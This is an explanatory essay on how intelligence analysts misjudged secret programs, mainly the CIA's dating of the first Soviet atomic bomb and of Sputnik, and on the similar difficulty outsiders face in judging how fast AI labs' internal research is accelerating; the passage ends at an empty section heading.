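# Mirror imaging and worst-case incentives in estimates of secret programs, and in outside judgments of AI research speed

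## What does it mean to misjudge a secret program?

A secret program is an organized effort to build something, often a weapon, while hiding its progress from outsiders. Other governments still have to plan around it, so they ask intelligence analysts for estimates, which are written judgments about things their own side cannot observe directly. In the United States, the most formal kind is the National Intelligence Estimate, which the intelligence agencies agree on together, often with dissents on the record. Estimates have been badly wrong in both directions. American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came, and at other times governments have prepared for weapons that turned out not to exist. Intelligence officers and historians blame a few habits of reasoning for many of these errors. Anyone trying to judge from outside how fast research is moving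 inside AI companies now faces a similar problem.

An estimate may address whether a secret program exists, what it could do, what its owners intend, or how fast it is moving. Each question requires different evidence. A photograph of a test site can help show that a program exists, and a count of working engines can help show what it could do. Intentions are harder to establish because only a few leaders may know them, and those leaders can change their minds. Judging pace requires at least two observations some time apart, because a country with ten working engines may have built them in one year or in eight.

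Analysts often settle one of these matters with an argument about another. In 1977 American agencies had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Heuer (1999) recalls in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that many analysts, especially those who knew least about South Africa, tended to dismiss the evidence. They used an argument about intention, that the country had no enemy against whom a bomb would be useful, to answer a question about existence.

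CIA analysts made a similar mistake in October 1973, when they watched Egypt and Syria mobilize and judged war with Israel unlikely. They assumed that Egypt needed several years to rebuild the air force Israel had all but destroyed in 1967, and that a shrewd ruler would not start a war he expected to lose. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet-supplied surface-to-air missiles, and his government had deliberately encouraged the argument that Egypt had to rebuild its air force first. Jack Davis, a CIA analyst who ran the agency's course on intelligence successes and failures, gives this account in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*.

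Pace is hard to judge even when nobody is hiding anything. *Individual Reasoning* (Spellman, 2011) retells Daniel Kahneman's story about writing a high-school textbook with a group. After about a year, he asked each member how much longer the book would take, and the answers ran from 1.5 to 2.5 years. The group's curriculum expert then admitted that about 40 percent of such groups never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's group took eight. The members had pictured their own work going well, which psychologists call the inside view. The outside view starts from the record of similar projects. An analyst of a foreign weapons program would like to take the outside view too, but the available records of similar projects come mostly from the analyst's own country.

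### Three ways of filling a gap

Mirror imaging means filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as one's own side would in the same circumstances. This standard definition comes from Richards Heuer, whose book collects articles written for internal use at the CIA between 1978 and 1986. People can mirror-image working methods as well as decisions. For example, an engineer guessing how a rival will build a rocket may describe how they would build it themselves. After American intelligence failed to predict India's 1998 nuclear tests, Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, called the underlying attitude the "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

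Accusing analysts of mirror imaging is easy and can be unfair. Davis thought veteran analysts had good reason to resent the charge. Many who tried to predict Nikita Khrushchev's behavior before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had spent years learning how Soviet leaders behaved, and they were not naively asking what an American would do. On Davis's account in Bruce, analysts mirror-image when such knowledge runs out and they fill the gaps with whatever would make sense to someone trained in America. Heuer concedes that analysts may have no alternative when they lack insight into the other side, but in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* he advises them to put little confidence in the result.

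One's own experience can be a good guide to how others will fare, up to a point. Spellman describes an experiment in which people who had to solve anagrams themselves judged fairly well how hard others would find them. People who had earlier seen the answers in a list of words, and did not necessarily remember them, solved the anagrams faster. They used their own speed to judge the difficulty for others, and judged badly. Anagrams are very different from weapons, but analysts whose country has already solved a problem are in a somewhat similar position to the people who had seen the list.

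Capacity-equals-output reasoning means inferring what a program makes or achieves from the plant, material, staff or computing power it could use. It appeals to analysts because a large building is much easier to see than the work inside it. This reasoning tends to produce overestimates, since plants stand idle, parts run short and new staff need training. A ceiling error leads to underestimates. The analyst assumes that a shortage, of uranium or chips for example, will limit a program's progress, but the shortage turns out to be smaller than the analyst thought, or the program finds a way around it.

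A worst-case estimate describes the most that a rival could achieve. Such estimates are useful, since an officer designing an air defense needs to know how many bombers might come, but readers go wrong when they take one as a description of what the rival will probably achieve. If an agency punishes analysts more for overlooking a threat than for inventing one, they have a reason to put the worst case on the first page. An institution that prefers calm gives them a reason to play it down.

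An invented case shows how these habits can lead analysts to very different estimates from the same evidence. Satellite photographs reveal a new assembly hall in a country that wants missiles. A hall of that size produces ten missiles a month in the analysts' own country. Observers have also recorded three test flights, two of which failed. Unknown to the analysts, the plant will make 30 crude missiles this year because its managers can obtain only 30 sets of guidance parts.

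An analyst prone to mirror imaging assumes that the rival, like engineers at home, would never begin production before twenty successful flights. The rival has had only one, so the analyst concludes that the hall must be for something else and estimates zero missiles for the year. A colleague who reasons from capacity multiplies ten missiles a month by twelve months and estimates 120. The defense ministry then asks for the most the plant could produce, so a third analyst assumes a night shift and answers 240. That answer is correct as a maximum, but a minister leaves out the words "at most" and tells parliament that the rival is building 240 missiles a year.

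Mirror imaging gave the lowest estimate here only because engineers at home did not usually rush half-tested designs into production. If they had, the same reasoning would have implied that the hall began production at once, and the estimate might well have been too high.

### Misses, false alarms and dates

Analysts miss a development when they fail to warn of something real, and they raise a false alarm when they warn of something that does not exist. With the same evidence, an agency can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, because both depend on how much evidence it requires before it issues a warning. A decade after the failure of 1973, the supervisor of the CIA's analysts of the Arab and Israeli armed forces explained that the analysts had decided not to panic until they saw one particular sign. When it came, they waited for another, and then for a third,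 by which time the war had begun. If they had required less evidence, they would have warned of the war, but they would also have issued warnings over earlier mobilizations that came to nothing, and officials who hear many false alarms stop listening.

Davis's essay in Bruce notes that critics rarely make much of it when analysts fail to foresee good news, such as the collapse of the East German regime. Famous intelligence failures are therefore a poor sample of all the errors that analysts have made.

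Estimates of pace usually come as dates, and how to judge them depends on which kind of date the analyst gave. A "most probable date" is the analyst's best single guess, and the fair way to score it is by its distance from the actual date, early or late. Over many such estimates, events should fall on both sides of the estimated dates, with somewhat more than half coming later, since a program can run late by decades but can run early only by the time remaining. An analyst who gives an "earliest possible date" is claiming that the event has almost no chance of happening sooner. That claim fails only if the event does happen sooner, so an event that comes years later does not count against it.

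Suppose analysts writing in 1950 gave 1952 as the earliest possible date for a rival's weapon and 1956 as the most probable. If the weapon appeared in 1955, they did well, missing by one year, but a critic who quotes only the 1952 date can make them look three years too alarmist. If the weapon appeared in 1951, their most probable date was five years too late, and their earliest possible date was also wrong, because they had ruled out a weapon that soon. American estimates of the first Soviet atomic bomb gave both kinds of date, so it matters which one a later writer quotes.

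Forecasters can avoid being wrong about an earliest possible date by naming tomorrow, so these dates need a further test. Over many cases, events should almost never come before the dates, but some should come soon after them; otherwise the dates are no use to a planner. Overconfidence tends to make the dates too late. Spellman reports that predictions people make with 90 percent confidence typically come true less than 90 percent of the time, so events are likely to come before "earliest possible" dates more often than forecasters intended.

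It also helps to decide, before the outcome is known, how an estimate will be scored. In experiments that Spellman describes, people read about the run-up to an obscure battle between the British and the Gurkhas. Some were told who had won and instructed to disregard it. They still rated that outcome as more likely, and thought that people who had not heard the result would have guessed it. Anyone who looks back on a failed estimate has the same bias, so the warning signs will seem clearer than they were.

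### Research inside an AI developer

The modern case concerns companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of their research aims to find better ways to train AI models. Staff propose a change, such as to the training data or the model's design, test it on a small scale, and use the changes that work in a much larger training run. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes the first stage of training, pretraining, as training a predictor on a very large body of data. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that succeeded. All of this uses compute, the computing power a company needs to train models, run them and test research ideas.

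Coding agents now do part of this work. These AI systems write, run and correct software over many steps with limited human direction. At Anthropic, according to its *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude at first only suggested code for an engineer to copy and paste, began to run code in 2025, and by 2026 was working on its own for longer stretches. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use agents all day, often in several sessions at once, for well-defined tasks that can take a skilled person up to a few days. The agents often fail. They finish 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, according to OpenAI figures reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a model.

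Uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's effective work. It differs from the factor by which overall progress speeds up. Suppose a project spends half its time on the researcher's own work and half waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips. If agents give the researcher an uplift of four, the project takes 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 of its former time, so it moves 1.6 times as fast. OpenAI similarly cautions about its own figures that research has many potential bottlenecks and that the overall pace will probably lag behind measures such as the amount of code.

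Pretraining loss is one of two measures of the models themselves that come up often. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, so lower is better. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Developers often convert it to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right continuation a one in four chance would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. OpenAI has published this measure for 13 of its models, using a fixed set of data from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the figure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that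 teaches a model to write code and solve science problems.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures the capability of the finished model. The research group Epoch AI combines results from 41 standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score, with more credit for doing well on the harder ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, gets 150 (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. Models with similar pretraining loss can differ in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain.

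Outsiders can see a fair amount of this, more than they can see of most weapons programs, because AI companies sell what they make. Anyone can test a released model. Companies publish selected figures about their research, their job advertisements and staff numbers give some idea of hiring, and large data centers are hard to hide. There are also public records of what people achieve with the models. In an August 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used public counts of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for a speedup.

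Outsiders cannot see a company's unreleased models, its experiments (especially the failed ones), its training methods, or how it divides its compute among them. Such details would help rivals, and Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated even to publish its loss figures for that reason. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data in 2026 but then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The hidden information can change an outsider's conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who plotted only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept to its old rate, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included.

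## Why did American analysts date the first Soviet atomic bomb four years too late?

The analysts dating the first Soviet atomic bomb had far less evidence. Soviet physicists had stopped discussing atomic energy in public when the Second World War began, and the secret police ran the plants, which lay deep inside the country. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, reports that by March 1948 CIA officers in the field thought no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb, American analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

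American analysts took their timetable from the American bomb project. That timetable was nearly right, but they expected the Soviets to fall behind it, partly because they believed the Soviets were short of uranium ore.

### More precise and less accurate

The first estimate was one paragraph in ORE 3/1, a paper of 31 October 1946 on several kinds of Soviet weapons. ORE was the Office of Reports and Estimates, the analytical arm of the organization that became the CIA a year later. Its analysts thought the Soviets would probably be able to produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. They warned that any estimate of Soviet production over the next ten years was "at best educated guesswork".

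In December 1947 the office said the Soviets would almost certainly not have a bomb before 1951 and doubted they would have one before 1953, but it declined to name a probable date. By July 1948 it had put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. Analysts repeated both dates on 24 August 1949.

The midpoint of the 1946 range was the start of 1952, 28 months after the actual test. After nearly three more years of work, analysts had a more precise estimate of mid-1953, but it was 46 months after the test, a year and a half further off than the earlier midpoint.

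Analysts kept repeating the date even after the test. An Air Force weather plane picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific on 3 September. On 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the Soviet explosion, ORE issued a paper that again gave mid-1953, according to Burr (2009), who edited declassified documents on the episode. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee in October that the agency had been off by only "a few months". He was counting from the earliest possible date, and even that was later than the test. The committee's chairman answered by reading out the most probable date.

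### An American timetable

Many of the analysts were physicists and engineers from the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic program. They had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers. When that failed, they estimated what they could from a distance, such as industrial capacity, raw materials and the size of plants, and used the American project to turn these estimates into dates. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to Truman, Hillenkoetter acknowledged that it was still necessary to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to project the available information forward.

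In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir of his work in the section, Henry Lowenhaupt recalls that the Army engineers who ran it worked out the least time a job could take, then judged how far it was likely to slip. The estimates have the same structure. The earliest possible date appears to be the engineers' minimum, and the most probable date that minimum plus slippage.

Analysts expected the Soviets to make a plutonium bomb. To make one, engineers load uranium metal into a reactor, which turns a little of it into plutonium, and chemists then extract the plutonium. The American project had started its first small reactor on 2 December 1942 and tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, 31 and a half months later.

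In a report of 1 June 1947, the analysts judged that the Soviets had made only enough uranium metal for a very small pilot reactor like the American one of December 1942. They assumed "in the worst case" that the Soviets would progress from that day at the American rate, which meant a bomb in 31 and a half months. This made January 1950 "the absolute lower limit" for a single bomb.

So the worst case was that the Soviets would be as fast as the Americans had been. The analysts offered no faster case, although there were reasons to consider one. Steury points out that the Soviets knew a bomb could work, which the Americans had not known when they began. The Soviets could also read the official American account of the project, published in 1945, and had German specialists working for them.

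The Soviets kept almost exactly to the American pace. Their first research reactor had started in Moscow on 25 December 1946, five months before the June report. Adding the American interval of 31 and a half months gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the actual test. The close match is partly luck, but it shows that the error in the earliest possible date came almost entirely from the starting date rather than the timetable. In 1948 and 1949 the analysts still believed that the first Soviet reactor had started in mid- to late 1947. Adding the same interval to late 1947 gives their earliest possible date of mid-1950.

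### The uranium ceiling

Uranium seemed to be the one part of the Soviet program that outsiders could measure, because geologists had surveyed the country before the war. The surveys showed no rich deposits. The United States controlled most of the world's high-grade ore, which was at least 50 percent uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2 percent. An Anglo-American trust bought up foreign sources, and from April 1946 export controls covered equipment that might help process uranium. According to Steury, analysts thought the shortage of good ore canceled any advantage the Soviets might have gained from German scientists or spying.

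The best evidence against this came from Bitterfeld, an industrial town in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a plant there told the Americans in Berlin that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Chemists can produce uranium metal by heating uranium oxide or fluoride with calcium, which takes up the oxygen or fluorine.

By mid-January 1947, further sources had raised the figure to 30 tons a month. Steury says the plant was shipping this amount. Lowenhaupt, who worked on the case at the time, says the Russians required it, and mentions shortages of vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel at the plant. Lowenhaupt's version is probably more accurate. If so, the 30 tons is evidence of what the Soviets planned rather than what they had received.

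American companies made three to five tons of calcium a year, so the Soviets were asking one German plant for 72 to 120 times as much. This comparison slightly overstates how unusual the order was, because American uranium plants used cheaper magnesium instead, and German industry during the war had used about five tons of calcium a month to make radio tubes, as well as calcium alloys for railway bearings. But none of those German uses required distilled calcium. Making uranium for a reactor did, because traces of boron or cadmium absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. The Russian specifications allowed less than one part per million of either.

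The analysts checked this evidence carefully. British colleagues surveyed other uses of calcium in case the order was a false trail. A laboratory in Iowa tested samples and found them good enough for American reactors. An agent inside the plant obtained a shipping document showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal, near Moscow, on 26 July 1947. A team of German chemists under Nikolaus Riehl was producing uranium metal there.

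Thirty tons of calcium could produce 60 tons of uranium metal, according to figures in Lowenhaupt's earlier memoir, *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*. Each atom of uranium in the compound requires two of calcium, so a ton of calcium can yield at most about three tons of uranium, and a yield of two tons leaves room for waste.

In the June 1947 report, the analysts estimated that the Soviets had a stock of 514 tons of uranium oxide, containing about 440 tons of uranium, and reserves of another 2,200 tons of uranium. At 60 tons a month, the plants would have used up the stock in a little over seven months, and the stock and reserves together in 44 months.

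The analysts inferred from the calcium order that the Soviets were building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. According to Lowenhaupt, two such reactors would need 200 tons of uranium to fill them and about 500 tons a year to run. By those figures, the reserves estimated in the report would have lasted almost five years, if miners could dig the uranium fast enough. The analysts still concluded that a project of this size "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves".

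The Soviets had ordered far more calcium than they could use with the uranium the surveys showed. American analysts kept their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves and discounted the calcium order. Lowenhaupt later called this hubris. He writes that it had not occurred to anyone that the Russians might be planning with full engineering information and that the American figures for their uranium might be too low.

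The figures were too low. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that were poor by American standards but usable, and Western analysts had no direct evidence of them. The analysts raised their estimate of reserves in the summer of 1948 after talking to geologists again, but the mismatch persisted. In mid-1949 they calculated that the Soviet stock of distilled calcium could have produced 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but their ore estimate allowed for probably 850 tons and possibly 1,320. They compromised by assuming one large reactor instead of two.

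### Could a shortage of ore delay the first bomb?

A first bomb needs little uranium compared with these totals. The analysts expected a reactor to yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium from each ton of uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, so the Soviets would have had to process only 15 to 30 tons of uranium for a similar bomb. A reactor has to hold much more than that to run, but the 440 tons the analysts believed the Soviets already had would have filled both suspected reactors twice.

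Ore therefore limited how many bombs the Soviets could build much more than when they could build the first. The CIA memorandum of July 1948 treats ore this way. It cites a higher estimate of uranium reserves as the reason for increasing the number of bombs the Soviets might have by 1955. The new maximum was 20 if the first bomb came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950. The memorandum does not connect the larger reserves with the date of the first bomb.

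The supposed shortage seems to have affected the date less directly, by making the whole program look undersupplied. In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the best information showed it "not proceeding well", and a year later Hillenkoetter told Truman that the lack of progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority. A March 1948 report added that a shortage of laboratory equipment was keeping Soviet atomic plants close to the limit of what they could do. Steury thinks this belief that isolation was holding the program back probably explains why the expected date slipped to 1953 or later.

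If the analysts had fully believed the calcium figures, they would instead have overestimated the power of the first Soviet production reactor. It was 100 megawatts, a fifth of what they had inferred from the order. The size of an order also could not show when a reactor would start.

The purity requirements did contain a clue to that. In November 1946 the Russians sent Bitterfeld a list of permitted impurities worked out from theory alone. In February 1947 they replaced it with a much more realistic one. Lowenhaupt attributes the change to the Moscow reactor, which had started running in between, so the Russians now knew what impurities a reactor would tolerate. The analysts noticed the change at the time but thought it came from experiments on a small mock-up. If they had guessed right, their own method would have given August 1949 as the earliest possible date.

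In 1949 the analysts found a second apparent limit on the Soviet program. A reactor of this type needs heavy water or very pure graphite to slow neutrons down. In a covering note to the estimate of 1 July 1949, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote that there was now definite proof of a large Soviet program to make heavy water. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951, and he called their stock of heavy water "the absolutely limiting factor". The analysts had no evidence, not even poor-quality rumors, of Soviet graphite pure enough for a reactor. The estimate kept mid-1950 as the earliest date for a bomb because the analysts could not rule out graphite, and because the Soviets appeared to have finished a plant for extracting plutonium.

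The Soviets had in fact chosen graphite in 1946 because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, and a graphite reactor in the Urals made the plutonium for the first bomb. The calcium might have helped here too. A heavy-water reactor can run on much less pure uranium than a graphite one, so the strict Russian limits pointed to graphite. Lowenhaupt supposes that the analysts missed this because the Americans used the same pure uranium in both kinds of reactor and the analysts assumed the Russians might do the same, which is an example of mirror imaging.

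Arneson also explained that military planners used these estimates and wanted to be safe, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably fast. The analysts thought they were leaning toward an early date, but even their earliest estimate was ten months too late.

### The extra three years

Most of the error is the three years between mid-1950 and mid-1953. Neither Steury nor Lowenhaupt reports a calculation behind those years, which look like a general allowance for Soviet slowness.

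Many well-informed Americans expected the Soviets to take even longer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted that they would need 20 years. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces this forecast to conversations with the industrialists who had built the project's plants. In May 1945 Groves telephoned an official of DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant at Hanford. The official remembered an ammonia plant in Moscow where the workers "allowed machinery to pound itself to death". Even with the exact plans, he thought, the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like Hanford.

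On 1 June 1945 more executives gave their views to the committee on postwar atomic policy. A vice president of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to copy its plant for separating uranium by gaseous diffusion. But DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, said a plant like Hanford would take "at least four or five years", provided the Soviets had the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse thought a different kind of separation plant would need at least three years to become fully operational, even with German help. Carpenter's estimate was for the route the Soviets actually took, and it implied 1949 or 1950 at the earliest. Groves nevertheless grew more confident in his own forecast as he listened. In a June 1948 magazine article he wrote that the Soviets could not have built a bomb in less than a decade even if the United States had sent them its complete blueprints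 at the end of the war.

Houghton calls this a classic case of mirror imaging, and it partly was, but contempt for Soviet industry caused a larger error, at least in these forecasts. Groves described the Soviets' task as copying the entire American effort, including the 12,000 construction drawings for the gaseous diffusion plant, though a first plutonium bomb did not require such a plant. But someone who thought the Soviets would work just as the Americans had would have expected a bomb by about 1950. To forecast 20 years, Groves had to believe that the Soviets were much less capable. Truman shared that belief. He had thought they would never match the American achievement, and in 1949 he wondered how "those Asiatics" had managed it. Many of the CIA's analysts had worked under Groves, but Houghton, Steury and Lowenhaupt cite no document showing that the analysts took their extra three years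 from him.

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee forecast in July 1948 that the Soviets would have a bomb by January 1951, mainly because it believed they were short of usable uranium. British officers had also seen the Bitterfeld evidence. Steury does not make clear whether January 1951 was the committee's best guess. If it was, the forecast was only 16 months late, and believing in the same shortage did not have to lead analysts to estimate 1953.

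### What the post-mortems blamed

On 29 September 1949 Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", by which he meant that estimates of Soviet uranium rested entirely on prewar geology. Steury agrees that the ore figures did great harm, but thinks the analysts failed more generally to put their evidence together. He suggests that people with scientific training may have been uncomfortable with "softer" information from spies. That suggestion does not fit very well with Lowenhaupt's account, in which his colleagues trusted their sources at Bitterfeld and used the results in estimates as fast as they could produce them. They rejected only what the agents' reports about calcium implied about uranium.

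Others blamed poor coordination, but on this question the agencies did coordinate, and they agreed on the wrong date. The State Department, the Army, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission all examined and agreed to the July 1948 estimate, and a joint committee of the agencies wrote the July 1949 estimate. Kuhns, who has written a history of ORE, does describe other agencies guarding their own judgments and ignoring the office's authority, and a committee of three intelligence veterans criticized the office severely in January 1949.

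Inattention among senior officials may help explain why none of them asked the nuclear specialists how good their uranium ore figures were. ORE produced about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none dealt only with the Soviet atomic program. Its managers were worried about the Berlin blockade and a possible communist election victory in Italy, and many of its analysts spent their mornings writing a daily summary for Truman. The nuclear specialists who made the estimate did not share that routine and studied the subject full time. At the end of 1948 they moved from ORE to a new Office of Scientific Intelligence.

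American analysts also did not know how much Soviet spies had learned from the Manhattan Project, and as late as July 1950 they believed the spying had not helped the Soviets. Burr estimates that it saved them a year or two. Without the spying, the Soviets would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, still about two to three years before the date analysts thought most probable.

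## Who was surprised by Sputnik?

American analysts predicted the first Soviet satellite much better than the first Soviet bomb, but few people outside the government knew it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, an aluminum sphere 22 inches across and weighing about 184 pounds, with a radio transmitter, on 4 October 1957. By the time Radio Moscow announced the launch, the satellite had passed over the United States twice unnoticed, according to NASA's *Sputnik Night*. Critics soon called the episode an intelligence failure, and many people still do.

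The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 surprised both analysts and the public. Sputnik plainly shocked the American public because it contradicted what they had taken for granted, but they may never have seen the analysts' estimates. To find out whether Sputnik also surprised the analysts, one has to compare it with the estimates they wrote beforehand.

### The estimates before the launch

The first estimated date for a Soviet satellite appears in the CIA's *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs* (1955), a National Intelligence Estimate of 20 December. Analysts thought the Soviets were trying to develop a satellite as early as possible and could have a "relatively uninstrumented vehicle by 1958". They expected that by 1963 the Soviets would have one that could gather and transmit scientific data.

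Within weeks, CIA scientists moved these dates earlier. *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, a 2017 article by Ryan and Keeley in the CIA's own journal, quotes a January 1956 paper from the agency's Office of Scientific Intelligence. The office thought a launch was possible in late 1956 or early 1957 if the Soviets cared enough about being first and spared no expense. By October 1956 it had dropped the conditions and thought the Soviets would be able to launch a small satellite in early 1957.

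The last full estimate before the launch was the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957), issued as NIE 11-5-57 on 12 March. The analysts believed that the Soviet Union "has the capability of orbiting, in 1957, a satellite vehicle" that could collect scientific information. They gave a range, 1963 to 1965, only for a satellite substantially useful for military reconnaissance. In fifteen months they had moved their estimated date for a data-gathering satellite six years earlier.

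The date when a country is expected to have a capability works much like an "earliest possible date". The launch came in the estimated year, 1957, so the date was both safe and useful to a planner, but it was not a forecast. In May 1958 an estimator who reviewed the agency's record on the Soviet Union wrote that his colleagues had been very proud of themselves after Sputnik, "yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite".

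That is slightly harsh, because the analysts also wrote in the March estimate that the Soviets would probably make a major effort to be first. The United States had publicly promised a satellite by the end of 1958. A reader who put these facts together would have expected a Soviet launch in 1957 or 1958, but the analysts did not say so. On 5 July 1957 Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles that there was not yet enough evidence to say when the launch would probably come.

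Later CIA accounts make the warning sound firmer than it was. Ryan and Keeley write that officials "knew" a Soviet satellite would probably be in orbit by the end of 1957. On a web page introducing its declassified Sputnik papers, the CIA claims that its scientists reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. Yet the June article that Ryan and Keeley describe was hedged, and Dulles's July memo was even more cautious. The agency has an interest in the question. Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) says the release was meant to support the argument that there had been no intelligence failure.

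The evidence behind the estimates was thin. Analysts acknowledged in the foreword to the 1955 estimate that they had relied partly on extrapolating from American missile experience, much as their predecessors had done with the bomb. A CIA review of the March 1957 estimate found that it rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts. But this time the analysts had some direct evidence of Soviet work. German engineers who had worked in the Soviet Union had described designs for an engine with 100 tons of thrust, and the Soviets were testing many ballistic missiles at the Kapustin Yar range. The analysts also did not push back their date for the satellite because of a supposed shortage, as their predecessors had done for the bomb because of uranium.

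The analysts were less well prepared for the rocket. In March 1957 they had no direct evidence that the Soviets were developing an intercontinental ballistic missile, and thought one could be ready for use in 1960 or 1961. The Soviets announced a successful test in August 1957. A missile can take years to get from a first test to a working unit, so the test did not by itself contradict the estimate. But the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* includes a 12 September briefing in which Dulles told the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and defense policy, that the date might have to change. After Sputnik, Quarles told the council that Soviet skill in long-range rocketry was even more advanced than American officials had thought, although they had always believed the Soviets could launch a satellite.

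### What the Soviets had announced

Anyone who read the newspapers could have known that a Soviet satellite was coming. In April 1955 the Soviet government announced a commission on interplanetary travel, with six leading scientists as members. That July the White House promised an American satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a joint research program that would run from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviets soon said they would launch one too.

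Their statements about timing were less consistent. In April 1956 the CIA heard that Leonid Sedov, whom its officers regarded as the program's lead scientist, had said the Soviet satellites might not be ready during the Geophysical Year. CIA staff could not tell whether he was admitting to difficulties or trying to "reduce pressure for haste in the U.S. program". In the summer of 1957 a Soviet scientist told the Soviet press that the launch would come in the next few months. Another told a colleague that it would be in September or October, and the CIA had a report of that remark by 17 July.

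On 30 September a conference on the Geophysical Year opened in Washington. A Soviet delegate said he would not discuss details of the satellite because it was still being tested. The satellite was launched on the last day of the conference.

The July report stands out in hindsight, and readers may wonder why nobody acted on it. Eloise Page, a CIA officer who collected scientific intelligence, went further in an interview years later, recalling that by May 1957 her unit had "everything there was to know about the Sputnik", including a launch window from 20 September to 4 October. Ryan and Keeley found no report that early giving a date, and the July one is the earliest they cite. Page may have remembered one good report among several conflicting ones as certain knowledge.

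Page also remembered urging Colonel Jack White, who headed the missile division of the Office of Scientific Intelligence, to send policymakers a warning. He refused because the information came from the Soviets, whose public statements he never believed. She bet him a case of champagne that the satellite would go up. If her account is right, at least one senior analyst was surprised.

### What the White House knew

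President Eisenhower had heard about Soviet satellites several times before Sputnik. Dulles briefed the National Security Council in January 1957 on the judgment that the Soviets could launch a satellite early that year. In May he showed Eisenhower U-2 spy plane photographs of a second missile range at Tyuratam. His briefing on 18 July summarized the conclusions of the March estimate, according to the Office of the Historian. Andrew Goodpaster, who had been Eisenhower's staff secretary, recalled in 2000 that the president had said he had already been worrying about a Soviet satellite for three years or more.

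According to minutes in the papers of the National Security Council (1957), Dulles said on 10 October that the launch "had not come as a surprise". In the minutes, he then cites an estimate that the Soviets could launch at any time after November 1957, a month after Sputnik went up. Either Dulles or the note-taker probably got the year wrong, since CIA scientists had been saying for a year that the date was early 1957.

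Officials had also warned the president about the effect on American prestige. In May 1955 Eisenhower approved a policy paper stating that "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" would go to the first country to launch a satellite. That month his adviser Nelson Rockefeller called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". In April 1956 Herbert Scoville, a senior CIA scientist, warned of serious damage to American scientific prestige if the Soviets launched first. Wernher von Braun, who worked on the Army's rockets, had written much the same in 1954, according to the National Archives.

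Eisenhower nevertheless chose the slower of two American satellite projects. The Army could have used its existing Redstone rocket and launched about a year earlier than the Navy's Vanguard, which still needed two new stages. Vanguard offered better scientific instruments, and Eisenhower wanted to keep satellites from delaying military missiles or exposing their technology. He also wanted other countries to accept satellites passing over their territory, because the United States hoped to launch reconnaissance satellites later. Quarles told the council that the Soviets had been "very helpful" on this point, since Sputnik had flown over almost every country without a protest.

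### The people who had not read the estimates

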